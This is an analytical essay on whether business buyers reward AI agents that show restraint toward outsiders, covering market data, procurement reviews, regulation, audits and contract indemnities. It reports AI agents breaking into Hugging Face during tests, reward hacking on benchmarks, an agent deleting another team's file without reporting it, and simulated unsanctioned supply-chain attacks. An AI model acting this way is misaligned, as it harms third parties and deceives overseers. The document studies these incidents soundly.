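That inference has a gap, because an agent that a programmer starts in the morning may work alone until evening. But if most purchases are still of AI that a person supervises, most buyers have not yet had to decide how much they value restraint, and their past choices would be a poor guide to how they will buy agents that work alone.

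Safety could also matter without affecting market shares. A bank might consider only providers that publish safety tests, then choose among them on quality and price. If asked why it chose its provider, it would truthfully answer "performance". Anthropic and OpenAI both publish safety tests (VentureBeat counts 153 pages for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60 for GPT-5), so a bank with that rule could buy from either.

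Some evidence suggests that companies screen providers this way. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and popular with start-ups, but Tully and colleagues put them at 1% of enterprise API use, and Menlo's mid-2025 report mentions that large companies are reluctant to send requests to Chinese providers. The report also says that open models trailed the best closed ones by nine to twelve months, so companies had reason to pass them over on performance alone. The reluctance isn't universal, since Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer-facing features.

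### Did customers leave after the scandals?

Grok should be a good test of whether safety incidents drive business customers away, because few products have given cautious companies better reasons to leave. In July 2025 the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on X and praised Hitler. Around the following New Year, users had it produce sexualised images of real women and of children.

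But Grok seems to have had few business customers to lose. Menlo's mid-2025 survey is a rough baseline, since it closed on 10 July, two days after the Hitler posts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek had 87% of enterprise use, leaving 13% for all other providers. By November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market. Tully and colleagues divide the other 12% among Llama, Cohere, Mistral and "a long tail of smaller providers", which would have to include Grok. They also put open models at 11% of the market. If nearly all of that 11% came from outside the three leaders, Grok, Cohere and the other closed models from smaller providers had only about 1%.

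Grok's share is so small that a survey of a few hundred people would not detect it falling by half. The small share might be a sign that companies avoid Grok because of its conduct, but it might equally reflect a late start and a product designed around a social network. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need monthly figures for Grok's business sales and for those of a similar newcomer that had no scandal.

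The incidents of July 2026 involved companies with far more business customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, but there was no obvious sign of customers punishing OpenAI over the next three months. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and said that more than half came from enterprises, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, which is better known for safety, had the weaker quarter of the two. Businesses also kept spending on AI in general. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. That is slow growth by recent standards, but the incidents may not explain it, because Axios had already described resistance to the cost of AI in June.

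This is weak evidence that buyers don't care, for two reasons. First, Anthropic was not a clearly safer alternative for unhappy OpenAI customers, because its Claude Mythos 5 had targeted a real software project in the same month. Second, both episodes happened during tests, so customers could conclude that the products they had bought were not involved.

The other reason is that companies change provider slowly. If 11% do so in a year, as Menlo found in 2025, fewer than 3% do so in a quarter. If the attack on Hugging Face had doubled that rate for OpenAI, it would have lost roughly an extra 3% of its business customers by the end of September, and new sales to the rest could have completely hidden the loss. A company that uses several providers can also move work between them without cancelling anything, and that shift wouldn't show up in customer counts or total revenue.

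Victims' losses were small as well. A company deciding whether to drop OpenAI in August would have seen an alarming story, no reported damage and a product that still worked. This is a poor guide to how buyers would react if an agent already in commercial use emptied a stranger's bank account.

### Cheating rates and market shares

Since December 2026, buyers have had a public comparison of how often agents cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Gray Swan is an AI security start-up, so it benefits if companies worry about such results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times.

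Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI and Anthropic make all seven of the models that cheated least. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and two closed models did even worse, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The table compares some of the cheating rates with Menlo's market-share figures.

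| Provider | Share of enterprise spending on models, late 2025 | Model tested | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 27% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google | 21% | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | (as above) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | within the remaining 12% | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The two companies that sell most to businesses also have the best-behaved agents, but this doesn't show that businesses chose them for restraint. The buyers in the table made their choices a year before Gray Swan published anything, and chose earlier models. They could have noticed similar qualities in those models in their own work and chosen on that basis. They could also have chosen the providers with the most money and the best researchers, and those providers then produced agents that were both more capable and less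 likely to cheat.

On Menlo's figures, the order of the two leaders also conflicts with the theory. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Anthropic had the larger share. On a16z's figures OpenAI had the larger share, so whether the leader that cheats less also sells more depends on which investor's figures are right. Google is harder to place, because its two models are at opposite ends of the cheating scale and Menlo reports a single share for the whole company. With so few providers, how one company is counted can reverse the result.

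Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about outsiders, because most cheating of this kind, such as tampering with a test, hurts the buyer. Some of the scenarios come closer to restraint. Faisal reports that in one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The agent carelessly harmed people other than the person who gave the order, but they work for the same company and can complain to the same boss.

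Small cheats may be linked to worse conduct. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Cawley (2026) raises the same concern in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If this concern is right, more reliable models will also show some restraint toward outsiders.

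A buyer who judges a model's restraint only by its cheating score could easily miss other unsafe tendencies. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests, an earlier version of OpenAI's model attacked targets it had no permission to attack. It did so more often than two older OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may act differently.

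Definitions also vary. AISI counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. By that standard, an agent that invents a rival bid would not count as cheating unless the task's scope or rules excluded it. AISI also warns that its automated monitor misses some cases.

### A study that would settle it

All this evidence comes from products that combine restraint, capability, price and brand, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters to buyers. A choice experiment can separate their effects. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of imaginary agents and ask which one they would buy. One might finish 92% of its tasks, cost $80,000 a year and deceive an outsider in one message out of 100. The other might finish 90%, cost $100,000 a year and deceive an outsider in one message out of 10,000. The researchers would vary each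 feature independently across many pairs, so that the restrained agent was sometimes more capable and sometimes cheaper.

From the choices they could estimate how much weight managers give to each feature:

value of an agent = (a × tasks finished) + (b × restraint) − (c × price)

Restraint is 1 for the honest agent and 0 for the other, tasks finished are in percentage points, and price is in thousands of dollars a year. If the estimates were a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.02, managers would pay up to b ÷ c = 15, or $15,000 a year, for restraint, or give up b ÷ a = 3 percentage points of finished tasks. In the pair above, the honest agent costs $20,000 more and finishes two percentage points fewer tasks, a loss these managers would value at $10,000. They would buy the other agent, because the combined $30,000 disadvantage exceeds the $15,000 they would pay for restraint.

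To avoid repeating the mistake in Menlo's 2024 question, the experiment would need a separate feature for the buyer's own protection, such as how often the agent leaks company data. It should also vary what happens to the company after an agent deceives someone. It could tell half of the managers that victims usually discover the lie and sue, and the other half that victims almost never find out. If the $15,000 fell to nearly nothing in the second group, the sceptics would be right that companies pay only to protect themselves. If most of it remained, managers would be willing to pay for restraint that the law does not require, whether out of conscience, pride or fear of the press.

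People spend more freely in hypothetical choices than with real money, and few managers want to tell a researcher that they would buy the dishonest agent, so a second experiment should use real purchases. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models through a single connection, could show a random half of its business customers the models' cheating rates beside their prices. Any difference between what the two halves bought would be due to the information. Some customers could see a rate for harm to the buyer and others a rate for harm to outsiders, which would show whether both kinds of warning affect purchases. OpenRouter's customers lean towards start-ups and independent developers, though, so a cloud company with a catalogue of models would be a better place to study large enterprises.

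Such a trial would have to be large. If 11% of companies normally change provider in a year and the information raised that to 13%, researchers would need about 4,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The a16z survey had 100 companies and Menlo's mid-2025 survey had about 150. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000, enough for researchers to track a provider's customers after the next serious incident, provided they choose the comparison providers and the period before seeing the results.

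## What procurement teams require before an agent is approved

The conditions buyers set before signing also show what they care about. Supply Chain Dive reports that the software-review site G2 surveyed 1,169 business decision-makers and found that most of their companies had stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology. Stricter requirements help people outside these companies only if some of the requirements concern those people.

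Suppose the freight company is large and wants to buy its negotiating agent from an outside provider. The purchase will typically go through a security review, a legal and compliance review, a pilot and a contract negotiation, and the company will then monitor the agent in use. The order varies, and at each stage a different person can usually stop the purchase.

### The security review

The information security team sends the provider a long questionnaire about encryption, staff access, where the data will be stored and whether the provider trains models on it. The team can block the purchase if the agent might leak the customer list or give an attacker a way in.

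Providers often respond with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over its systems. The report always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the integrity of its data processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accountant checks things like whether former employees can still log in, but not whether the agent is honest, so a provider could have a clean report even if its agent invented a rival bid in every tenth message.

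Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an outside body certifies that a company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The company is also expected to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, including outsiders. But the certificate covers the company's management of AI, not its products, so a certified company can still sell an agent that lies. Unlike the insurance-linked standard AIUC-1, neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a score that the agent must reach.

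### The legal and compliance review

Lawyers, privacy officers and compliance staff can block the agent if using it would break a law or provoke a regulator. What they look for depends mostly on the industry and the country.

American banks have two relevant sets of federal guidance. The first, from 2023, advises a bank to investigate an outside supplier before choosing it, negotiate suitable terms, monitor the supplier's work and plan for the end of the relationship. The bank remains responsible even when it hires a supplier. The second concerns errors in the models that banks use to make estimates. In its *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), the Consumer Bankers Association supported applying the principles of both to AI, but complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently.

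In April 2026, bank regulators replaced their guidance on models and left out generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, agents are still subject to the general expectations about risk management and governance that apply to all banks.

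Bank supervisors have become more interested in AI. By June, they had begun asking about it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have an optional set of questions, documents and risk tiers for their examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

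On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the government's new name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that banks might control an agent more tightly the more damage it could do, however simple its technology. A basic agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The framework also treats AI as changing a bank's existing risks, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. An agent's lie to a supplier would therefore matter mainly if it exposed the bank to a legal claim or a loss.

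Insurers follow a different document, the model bulletin on AI that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in December 2023. Regulators in more than 20 states have issued versions of it. They expect insurers to keep a written programme for their use of AI, investigate their AI suppliers, and seek contract terms that let insurers audit those suppliers and require the suppliers to cooperate with regulators. The aim is to prevent decisions that harm consumers in ways insurance law already forbids, such as unfair discrimination. An insurer's lawyers would worry about an agent that wrongly rejected claims, but the bulletin gives them little reason to ask how the agent bargains with a car repair shop.

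The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also inform workers before using such a system at work, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

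The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The scope of the exemption depends on whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as a significant design change.

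Article 26 may never apply to the freight company, because an agent that negotiates prices with haulage firms is probably not high-risk. If the agent chose which individual owner-drivers got work based on how they had behaved, it might fall under the Act's rules on employment and self-employment. The lawyers would then have to consider the drivers' rights, but Article 26 would not apply if the agent invented a bid while negotiating with a firm.

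### The pilot

The department that wants the agent then tries it on real work, and can reject it if it performs badly or saves too little. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) reports on a survey of 123 senior operators, including chief executives and vice-presidents. They want to see a product work on their own data before they commit, worry about data leaks, and have almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. Yen runs a venture capital firm that invests in business AI and is advising founders on selling to these operators.

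Yen's respondents also want AI that completes whole tasks without waiting for a person, which is hard to combine with human approval. Roughly 70% of them don't measure AI's impact, and a company that doesn't know how its agent affects its own profits is unlikely to know how it affects suppliers.

A pilot might even favour the dishonest agent. If the freight company tried two agents for a month and compared the prices they obtained, the one that invented rival bids would probably get better prices. The company would notice the invention only if somebody checked the messages against real bids or rang the hauliers, and software trials don't normally include either check.

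### The contract

Procurement staff and lawyers can still refuse to sign because of price, liability or the right to inspect. The most detailed public template for these terms is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). It is a working document, not an official position, and Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the clauses as non-binding. Private companies can also use them, according to Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* says they are quickly becoming a reference for private contracts.

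A supplier that signs the clauses must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse. Before delivery, it must test the system against thresholds set in advance. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. A supplier that fails to fix the defects within a reasonable time is in default.

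This goes considerably further than a questionnaire, but the supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two of the provisions that would help outsiders most are optional. Under these, the supplier helps the buyer assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and explain decisions to the people affected. The supplier promises to cover third-party claims only if they concern intellectual property, data protection or similar rights. The next section examines this kind of gap.

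The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a light version for systems that are not high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a critique written before the AI Act was final, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases of AI to use the light version, and warned that if providers could judge for themselves whether a use was high-risk, they might manipulate that judgment to avoid the stricter version.

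### Requirements for agents in use

Once the agent is in use, its manager, the risk department or internal auditors can suspend it. The OCC's framework and the EU clauses each contain requirements that matter more for software that takes actions than for software that only answers questions.

- **Permissions.** The OCC's framework starts with a documented purpose and the actions the agent may take. The freight company could let its agent send offers but not sign contracts or enter other companies' systems.
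- **Human approval.** The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Companies can easily require approval for payments above a certain size. An invented bid has no size, so a rule of that kind would miss it.
- **Logs.** Under the EU clauses, a system must automatically record events that could reveal a risk to people. Giving the buyer access in real time is optional.
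- **Shutdown.** The clauses require a stop button, or something similar, that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.
- **Model changes.** The supplier must update its documents with every substantial modification and repeat its assessment of the system.

The clauses leave a gap for planned model upgrades. A modification is substantial only if the supplier did not foresee or plan for it in its first assessment, and it also affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A supplier that planned regular model upgrades could argue that none of them is substantial. Customers move to new models so quickly that an agent the freight company approved in January might well be running on a different model by July.

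Some companies will struggle to show that they have done any of this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Real evidence would include the reviewer's name, the conditions that trigger an intervention and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. Most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but many cannot prove that those policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

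### Whom the requirements protect

The table sorts 16 of the main requirements by the interest they mainly protect. Some protect more than one. Requirements designed to protect people's health, safety or rights count as protecting outsiders, even if many of those people are the buyer's customers.

| Requirement | Found in | Mainly protects | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | SOC 2 | Buyer's data | Accountant |
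| Limits on the supplier's use of the buyer's data | EU model clauses | Buyer's data | Buyer, if it audits |
| Policies and responsibilities for AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Buyer's legal position | Certifier |
| Assessment of effects on people and society | ISO/IEC 42001 | Outsiders | Certifier (process only) |
| Investigation of suppliers | 2023 bank guidance | Buyer's legal position | Bank; examiners may review |
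| Defined list of permitted actions | OCC framework | Buyer's legal position | Bank; examiners may review |
| Human control matched to the risk | OCC framework | Buyer's legal position | Bank; examiners may review |
| Programme to prevent unlawful decisions about consumers | Insurance bulletin | Buyer's customers | Insurer; regulators may review |
| Competent human overseers | AI Act, Article 26 | Outsiders | Deployer; authorities may review |
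| Monitoring and suspension | AI Act, Article 26 | Outsiders | Deployer; authorities may review |
| Logs kept for six months | AI Act, Article 26 | Outsiders | Deployer; authorities may review |
| Notice to people affected by decisions | AI Act, Article 26 | Outsiders | Deployer; authorities may review |
| Management of risks to health, safety and rights | EU model clauses | Outsiders | Supplier; buyer may audit |
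| Stop button | EU model clauses | Outsiders | Supplier; buyer may audit |
| New assessment after substantial changes | EU model clauses | Buyer's legal position | Supplier; buyer may audit |
| Right to audit the supplier | EU model clauses | Buyer's legal position | Buyer |

On this generous count, seven of the 16 concern outsiders. Six come from European law or the European clauses, and one comes from ISO/IEC 42001. None of the seven would clearly stop an agent from inventing a bid, because they cover physical safety, fundamental rights and decisions about individuals but don't specifically address honesty in ordinary business dealings.

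None of the seven yet binds a private company that hasn't agreed to it. Certification is voluntary, the clauses bind only those who sign them, and the duties in Article 26 begin in December 2027 at the earliest. The freight company could therefore follow a demanding purchasing process today, satisfy everyone involved, and still buy an agent that cheats hauliers.

### Who checks the answers

Even a requirement about outsiders achieves little if the provider can meet it just by saying "yes". Accountants and certifiers check controls and processes, but in the EU clauses the supplier assesses its own system and the buyer decides whether an audit is worth paying for. The AI Act is similar. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 indicates that, among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and lending, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor.

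In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that buyers cannot rely on AI companies "checking their own homework". A company under pressure to release a model has a conflict of interest when it judges the model's safety, and much of the relevant evidence is confidential.

Competition among providers may not reward restraint if buyers cannot verify claims about testing. Suppose two providers tell a freight company that they test their agents for deceiving third parties. One has spent $3 million on the tests, or $3,000 for each of its 1,000 customers, and the other has only written a paragraph about testing. If the freight company cannot tell the difference, it will buy the cheaper agent, and the provider that paid for the tests will lose business. Economists call this adverse selection, and it could leave real demand for restraint unmet.

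Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify such claims. A provider that passed could then prove that it was different, and buyers would not each have to investigate it. One of the four kinds of risk they want auditors to cover, unintended behaviour, comes closer to restraint than anything in the table. It includes errors that harm third parties because a system pursues the wrong goal.

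One proposal for auditing AI developers describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models. The second, its near-term goal for the leading companies, would give auditors more confidential information so that they rely less on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

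Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the advanced AI they buy, with the strictest conditions in fields such as health and defence, because voluntary audits could put careful companies at a disadvantage. A large public buyer could make audits worthwhile for a provider, and private customers would benefit from the same results. This assumes that governments want restrained AI. The US government's terms on permitted uses, covered in a later section, are a reason to doubt that they always do.

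The proposal also covers only companies that develop advanced closed models, so a deployer could avoid it by choosing an open-weight one, and companies that only build products on other companies' models are exempt. An auditor might approve the model without learning that the freight company had told it to lie. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may be lenient towards companies that pay their fees. Some of the group also work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including AIUC, though they don't all endorse every claim in the paper.

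Government testing offers some evidence that outside checks work. Before some models were released, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But few purchasing departments could imitate these tests, which specialists ran on advanced models.

### Can a court enforce the paperwork?

Defenders of these procedures can reply that a promise may still matter later even if nobody checks it at signing. If a provider falsely tells the freight company that its agent refuses to deceive third parties, and the contract includes that answer, the company can sue. Under the EU clauses, a public buyer could also publish its auditors' findings, which might alert victims who would otherwise never have known.

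Regulators can use the same documents. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance on models, but they can still find unsafe practices or a violation of law if its risk management is weak. The risk to banks depends on how readily supervisors act. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

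European penalties should be a stronger incentive. From December 2027, a deployer that breaks Article 26 could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office will usually supervise agents that providers build on their own general-purpose models. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets the office inspect premises, examine records and order companies to explain their systems. A company that had filed a policy on human oversight but never followed it would risk a fine.

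Outsiders benefit less directly. The haulier has no contract with the provider, so it usually could not sue over a broken promise to the freight company. But it could ask a court to order the freight company to hand over its records. If the freight company had written that a person would review the agent's bids, and nobody did, the haulier would have good evidence of carelessness.

The freight company can use its records too. Brundage and colleagues present audits partly as a way for adopters to show in advance that they took reasonable care. This rewards careful companies, but certificates that don't measure honesty may also impress a judge.

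In the opening section's example, outsiders traced 60% of cases and recovered in 60% of those, so the deployer bore 36% of the harm, below the 42% at which restraint was worth buying. If better logs let outsiders trace 80% of cases, the deployer's share would rise to 48% and it would buy the restrained agent. But if the same logs also helped the deployer prove reasonable care, so that victims recovered in only 40% of traced cases, its share would fall to 32%, and it would have less reason to buy restraint than before the logs improved.

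## Indemnities and liability caps in AI contracts

If a haulier wins in court, the freight company has to pay, but its contract may let it recover some of the money from the AI provider, depending mainly on two kinds of clause. An indemnity is a promise to pay certain claims that outsiders bring against the other party. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Neither clause binds the haulier, who didn't sign the contract and can still collect from the freight company.

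### What providers promise to pay

Providers publish standard terms for customers that do not negotiate their own, and the indemnities in them cover only intellectual property claims. Under Anthropic's undated *Commercial Terms of Service*, as in force in November 2026, the company will defend a paying customer and pay the judgment if somebody alleges that using Claude, or Claude's output, "violates any third-party intellectual property right". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a similar indemnity covering output for API and enterprise customers. Google Cloud's terms, as of July 2026, do too.

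None of these promises covers claims for injury, discrimination, defamation or lost money. If Air Canada's chatbot had run on one of these models under these terms, the airline would still have had to pay Moffatt itself. An employer accused of rejecting older applicants because of their age would be in the same position. Of the third parties described so far, only copyright owners bring the kind of claim that a provider will pay.

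Buyers seem to have won this protection by asking for it. In September 2023 Microsoft said customers wanted to know whether they could use its Copilot assistants without worrying about copyright claims, and it promised to defend any who were sued. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within months. This is good evidence that competition can spread customers' demands without any agreement between providers. But these buyers wanted protection against publishers and authors, who can afford lawyers and were already suing AI companies, and they had less reason to ask for protection against hauliers.

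### When the agent acts

The terms protect customers less when an agent acts than when it writes. Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for its access to other systems, and for supervising it to avoid harm. Under another clause, an agent's actions "are not Generated Output", so Google's indemnity for generated output does not cover them.

The distinction between outputs and actions could matter even for copyright. In Mukherjee and Chang's example of the market report, a copyright owner might sue over the report, which is output, or over the agents' copying, which is an action. Google's output indemnity would probably cover only the first claim.

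A buyer could easily miss that Google Cloud's indemnity covers what Gemini Enterprise writes but not what its agents do. The product is on Google's list of indemnified services, but Google's terms also name it as an agentic service. Google also refuses to indemnify claims that arise from an agent's use of other companies' websites and services, which is where an agent is most likely to deal with outsiders.

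OpenAI makes customers responsible for the actions of its "dots and related agentic features" and for the content these share on the customer's behalf. Customers must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing actions and communications. Checking every message its agent sends would cost the freight company too much. It could check one in twenty and argue that this was appropriate, but the argument would be harder to defend if an unchecked message led to a lawsuit.

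Anthropic's commercial terms have no separate clause on AI agents. They make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review Claude's output.

Anthropic and OpenAI also limit their copyright indemnities in ways that particularly affect agents. Anthropic will not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining Claude with technology Anthropic did not provide. OpenAI's indemnity for output does not apply if the customer combined the output with other companies' products. An agent is usually a model connected to other companies' software, so a strict reading of OpenAI's wording could exclude most of what agents produce.

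### The cap is a ceiling, not a payment

When no indemnity applies, the deployer can still try to recover its loss from the provider by claiming breach of contract. Anthropic limits such claims to the fees the deployer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent, and it excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement also has a 12-month fee limit. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, still lists that limit in its machine-written summary of the January 2026 version.

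Customers get less protection for trial products. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* offer no indemnity for beta services and limit Anthropic's liability for them to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. A business that tries a new agent feature in beta therefore bears nearly all the risk.

The deployer may not recover even the capped amount, because it has to prove a breach first. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that their output is accurate. Its terms also replace all other understandings between the parties, so a salesperson's assurance that Claude never deceives suppliers would probably not count unless the deployer had it written into the contract. OpenAI goes slightly further in its May 2025 agreement and promises that the services will broadly match their documentation. If that documentation said the agent does not lie to third parties, a deployer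 could sue if it did.

The provider could also argue that damages paid to an outsider are an indirect loss, in which case the deployer might recover nothing.

The cap depends on fees, so it has little to do with how much harm an agent can do. A wholesaler that pays $20,000 a year for an agent negotiating $50m of contracts has a cap of $20,000. If the provider halves its prices, the cap falls to $10,000, although the agent can do as much damage as before.

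### What customers owe providers

Customers also indemnify AI vendors. Anthropic's customers must defend it against claims related to the data they submit, or to uses of Claude that break its usage policy or certain other rules. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement also covers any claim related to an application the customer has built, even if the customer followed every rule. The liability caps do not apply to these indemnities. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended the indemnity it requires from customers to cover breaches that involve AI agents, according to ConductAtlas.

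These clauses partly address the worry, raised by Mobley, that suing the vendor takes pressure off the buyers. Suppose a haulier sued OpenAI over a negotiating agent the freight company had built with its models. Under the May 2025 terms, OpenAI could make the freight company pay. The freight company would then have nearly as much reason to want an honest agent as if the haulier had sued it directly.

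A customer's indemnity protects the provider only if the customer has the money to pay it. If a court has found the provider liable, the provider has to pay whatever the customer can't. Providers that sell to many small companies therefore keep some financial interest in how those companies' agents behave.

### How a condition can buy restraint

Providers attach conditions to their copyright indemnities, some of which reward restraint. OpenAI will not pay if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Google's indemnity lapses for output created after the customer "disregards, disables, modifies, or circumvents" the tools it provides for responsible use. Google Cloud told customers that its indemnity assumed they were "following responsible AI practices". Microsoft's 2023 indemnity required customers to use its guardrails and content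 filters.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong such a condition can be. A publisher's AI system has a filter that stops it from reproducing copyrighted text. Turning the filter off raises the chance of a $3m copyright claim from 1% to 1.5% a year, but saves the publisher's staff $20,000 worth of time.

- With no indemnity, the filter avoids $15,000 of expected claims, so the publisher turns it off.
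- With an unconditional indemnity, the provider pays every claim, so the publisher gains nothing from the filter and turns it off.
- If the indemnity applies only while the filter is on, turning it off would expose the publisher to $45,000 of expected claims, so the publisher leaves it on.

The condition makes the filter worth three times as much to the publisher as it would be if the publisher bore its own losses. The authors also benefit, although they have no contract with either company.

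The haulier gets no such benefit, because no provider promises in its standard terms to pay claims over invented bids, so the haulier has no cover to lose by allowing them. The copyright conditions may not help much either. OpenAI's condition applies only to "relevant" features, which probably means those that bear on infringement. If so, a company could switch off a harassment filter and keep its copyright protection. Google's wording is broader, but losing the indemnity would still matter only if somebody brought a copyright claim.

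Rules about misuse come closer to protecting hauliers. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from using its services in ways that violate other people's rights and from bypassing its safety measures. If the freight company ordered its agent to lie and a haulier sued OpenAI, the freight company would owe OpenAI an uncapped indemnity. But the haulier could not normally enforce these rules, and OpenAI has little reason to enforce them unless somebody sues or complains.

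Providers can also suspend a customer's service. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its usage policy, and it is not liable for the customer's resulting losses. Google Cloud may do so if a customer does not fix a violation within 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas. A company whose agent handles thousands of negotiations could lose more from a week without it than from any haulier's claim.

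This threat depends on the provider noticing the misuse. For models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", it may keep a customer's inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it had agreed to keep less. A reviewer who saw thousands of messages about rival bids might become suspicious, but could not tell from the messages alone whether the bids were real. Anthropic would also lose a paying customer if it suspended the freight company, and a competitor might take that customer on.

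Customers that run open-weight models themselves avoid these controls, but usually give up the indemnity as well, including its protection against copyright claims. Google Cloud accepts no liability for such models and will not indemnify customers against claims about them, even when customers use them through its platform. The loss of copyright protection is significant for a publisher, but minor for a freight company whose agent writes about pallets and delivery dates.

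### A $2 million claim

Suppose an outsider wins $2m from a deployer over something its agent did. The indemnity does not apply, and the cap equals a year's fees of $300,000. If the deployer proves a breach and recovers the full cap, it bears $1.7m, or 85% of the award. If it also has an AI insurance policy that pays $1m, it bears $700,000, or 35%. Other terms would change the result, as shown in the table, which leaves out legal costs and premiums.

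| What the deployer recovers | What it bears | Share of the award |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.0m | 100% |
| The full cap of $300,000 | $1.7m | 85% |
| A negotiated cap of three years' fees, $900,000 | $1.1m | 55% |
| $1m from an insurer, nothing from the provider | $1.0m | 50% |
| The full cap and $1m from an insurer | $0.7m | 35% |
| The negotiated cap and $1m from an insurer | $0.1m | 5% |
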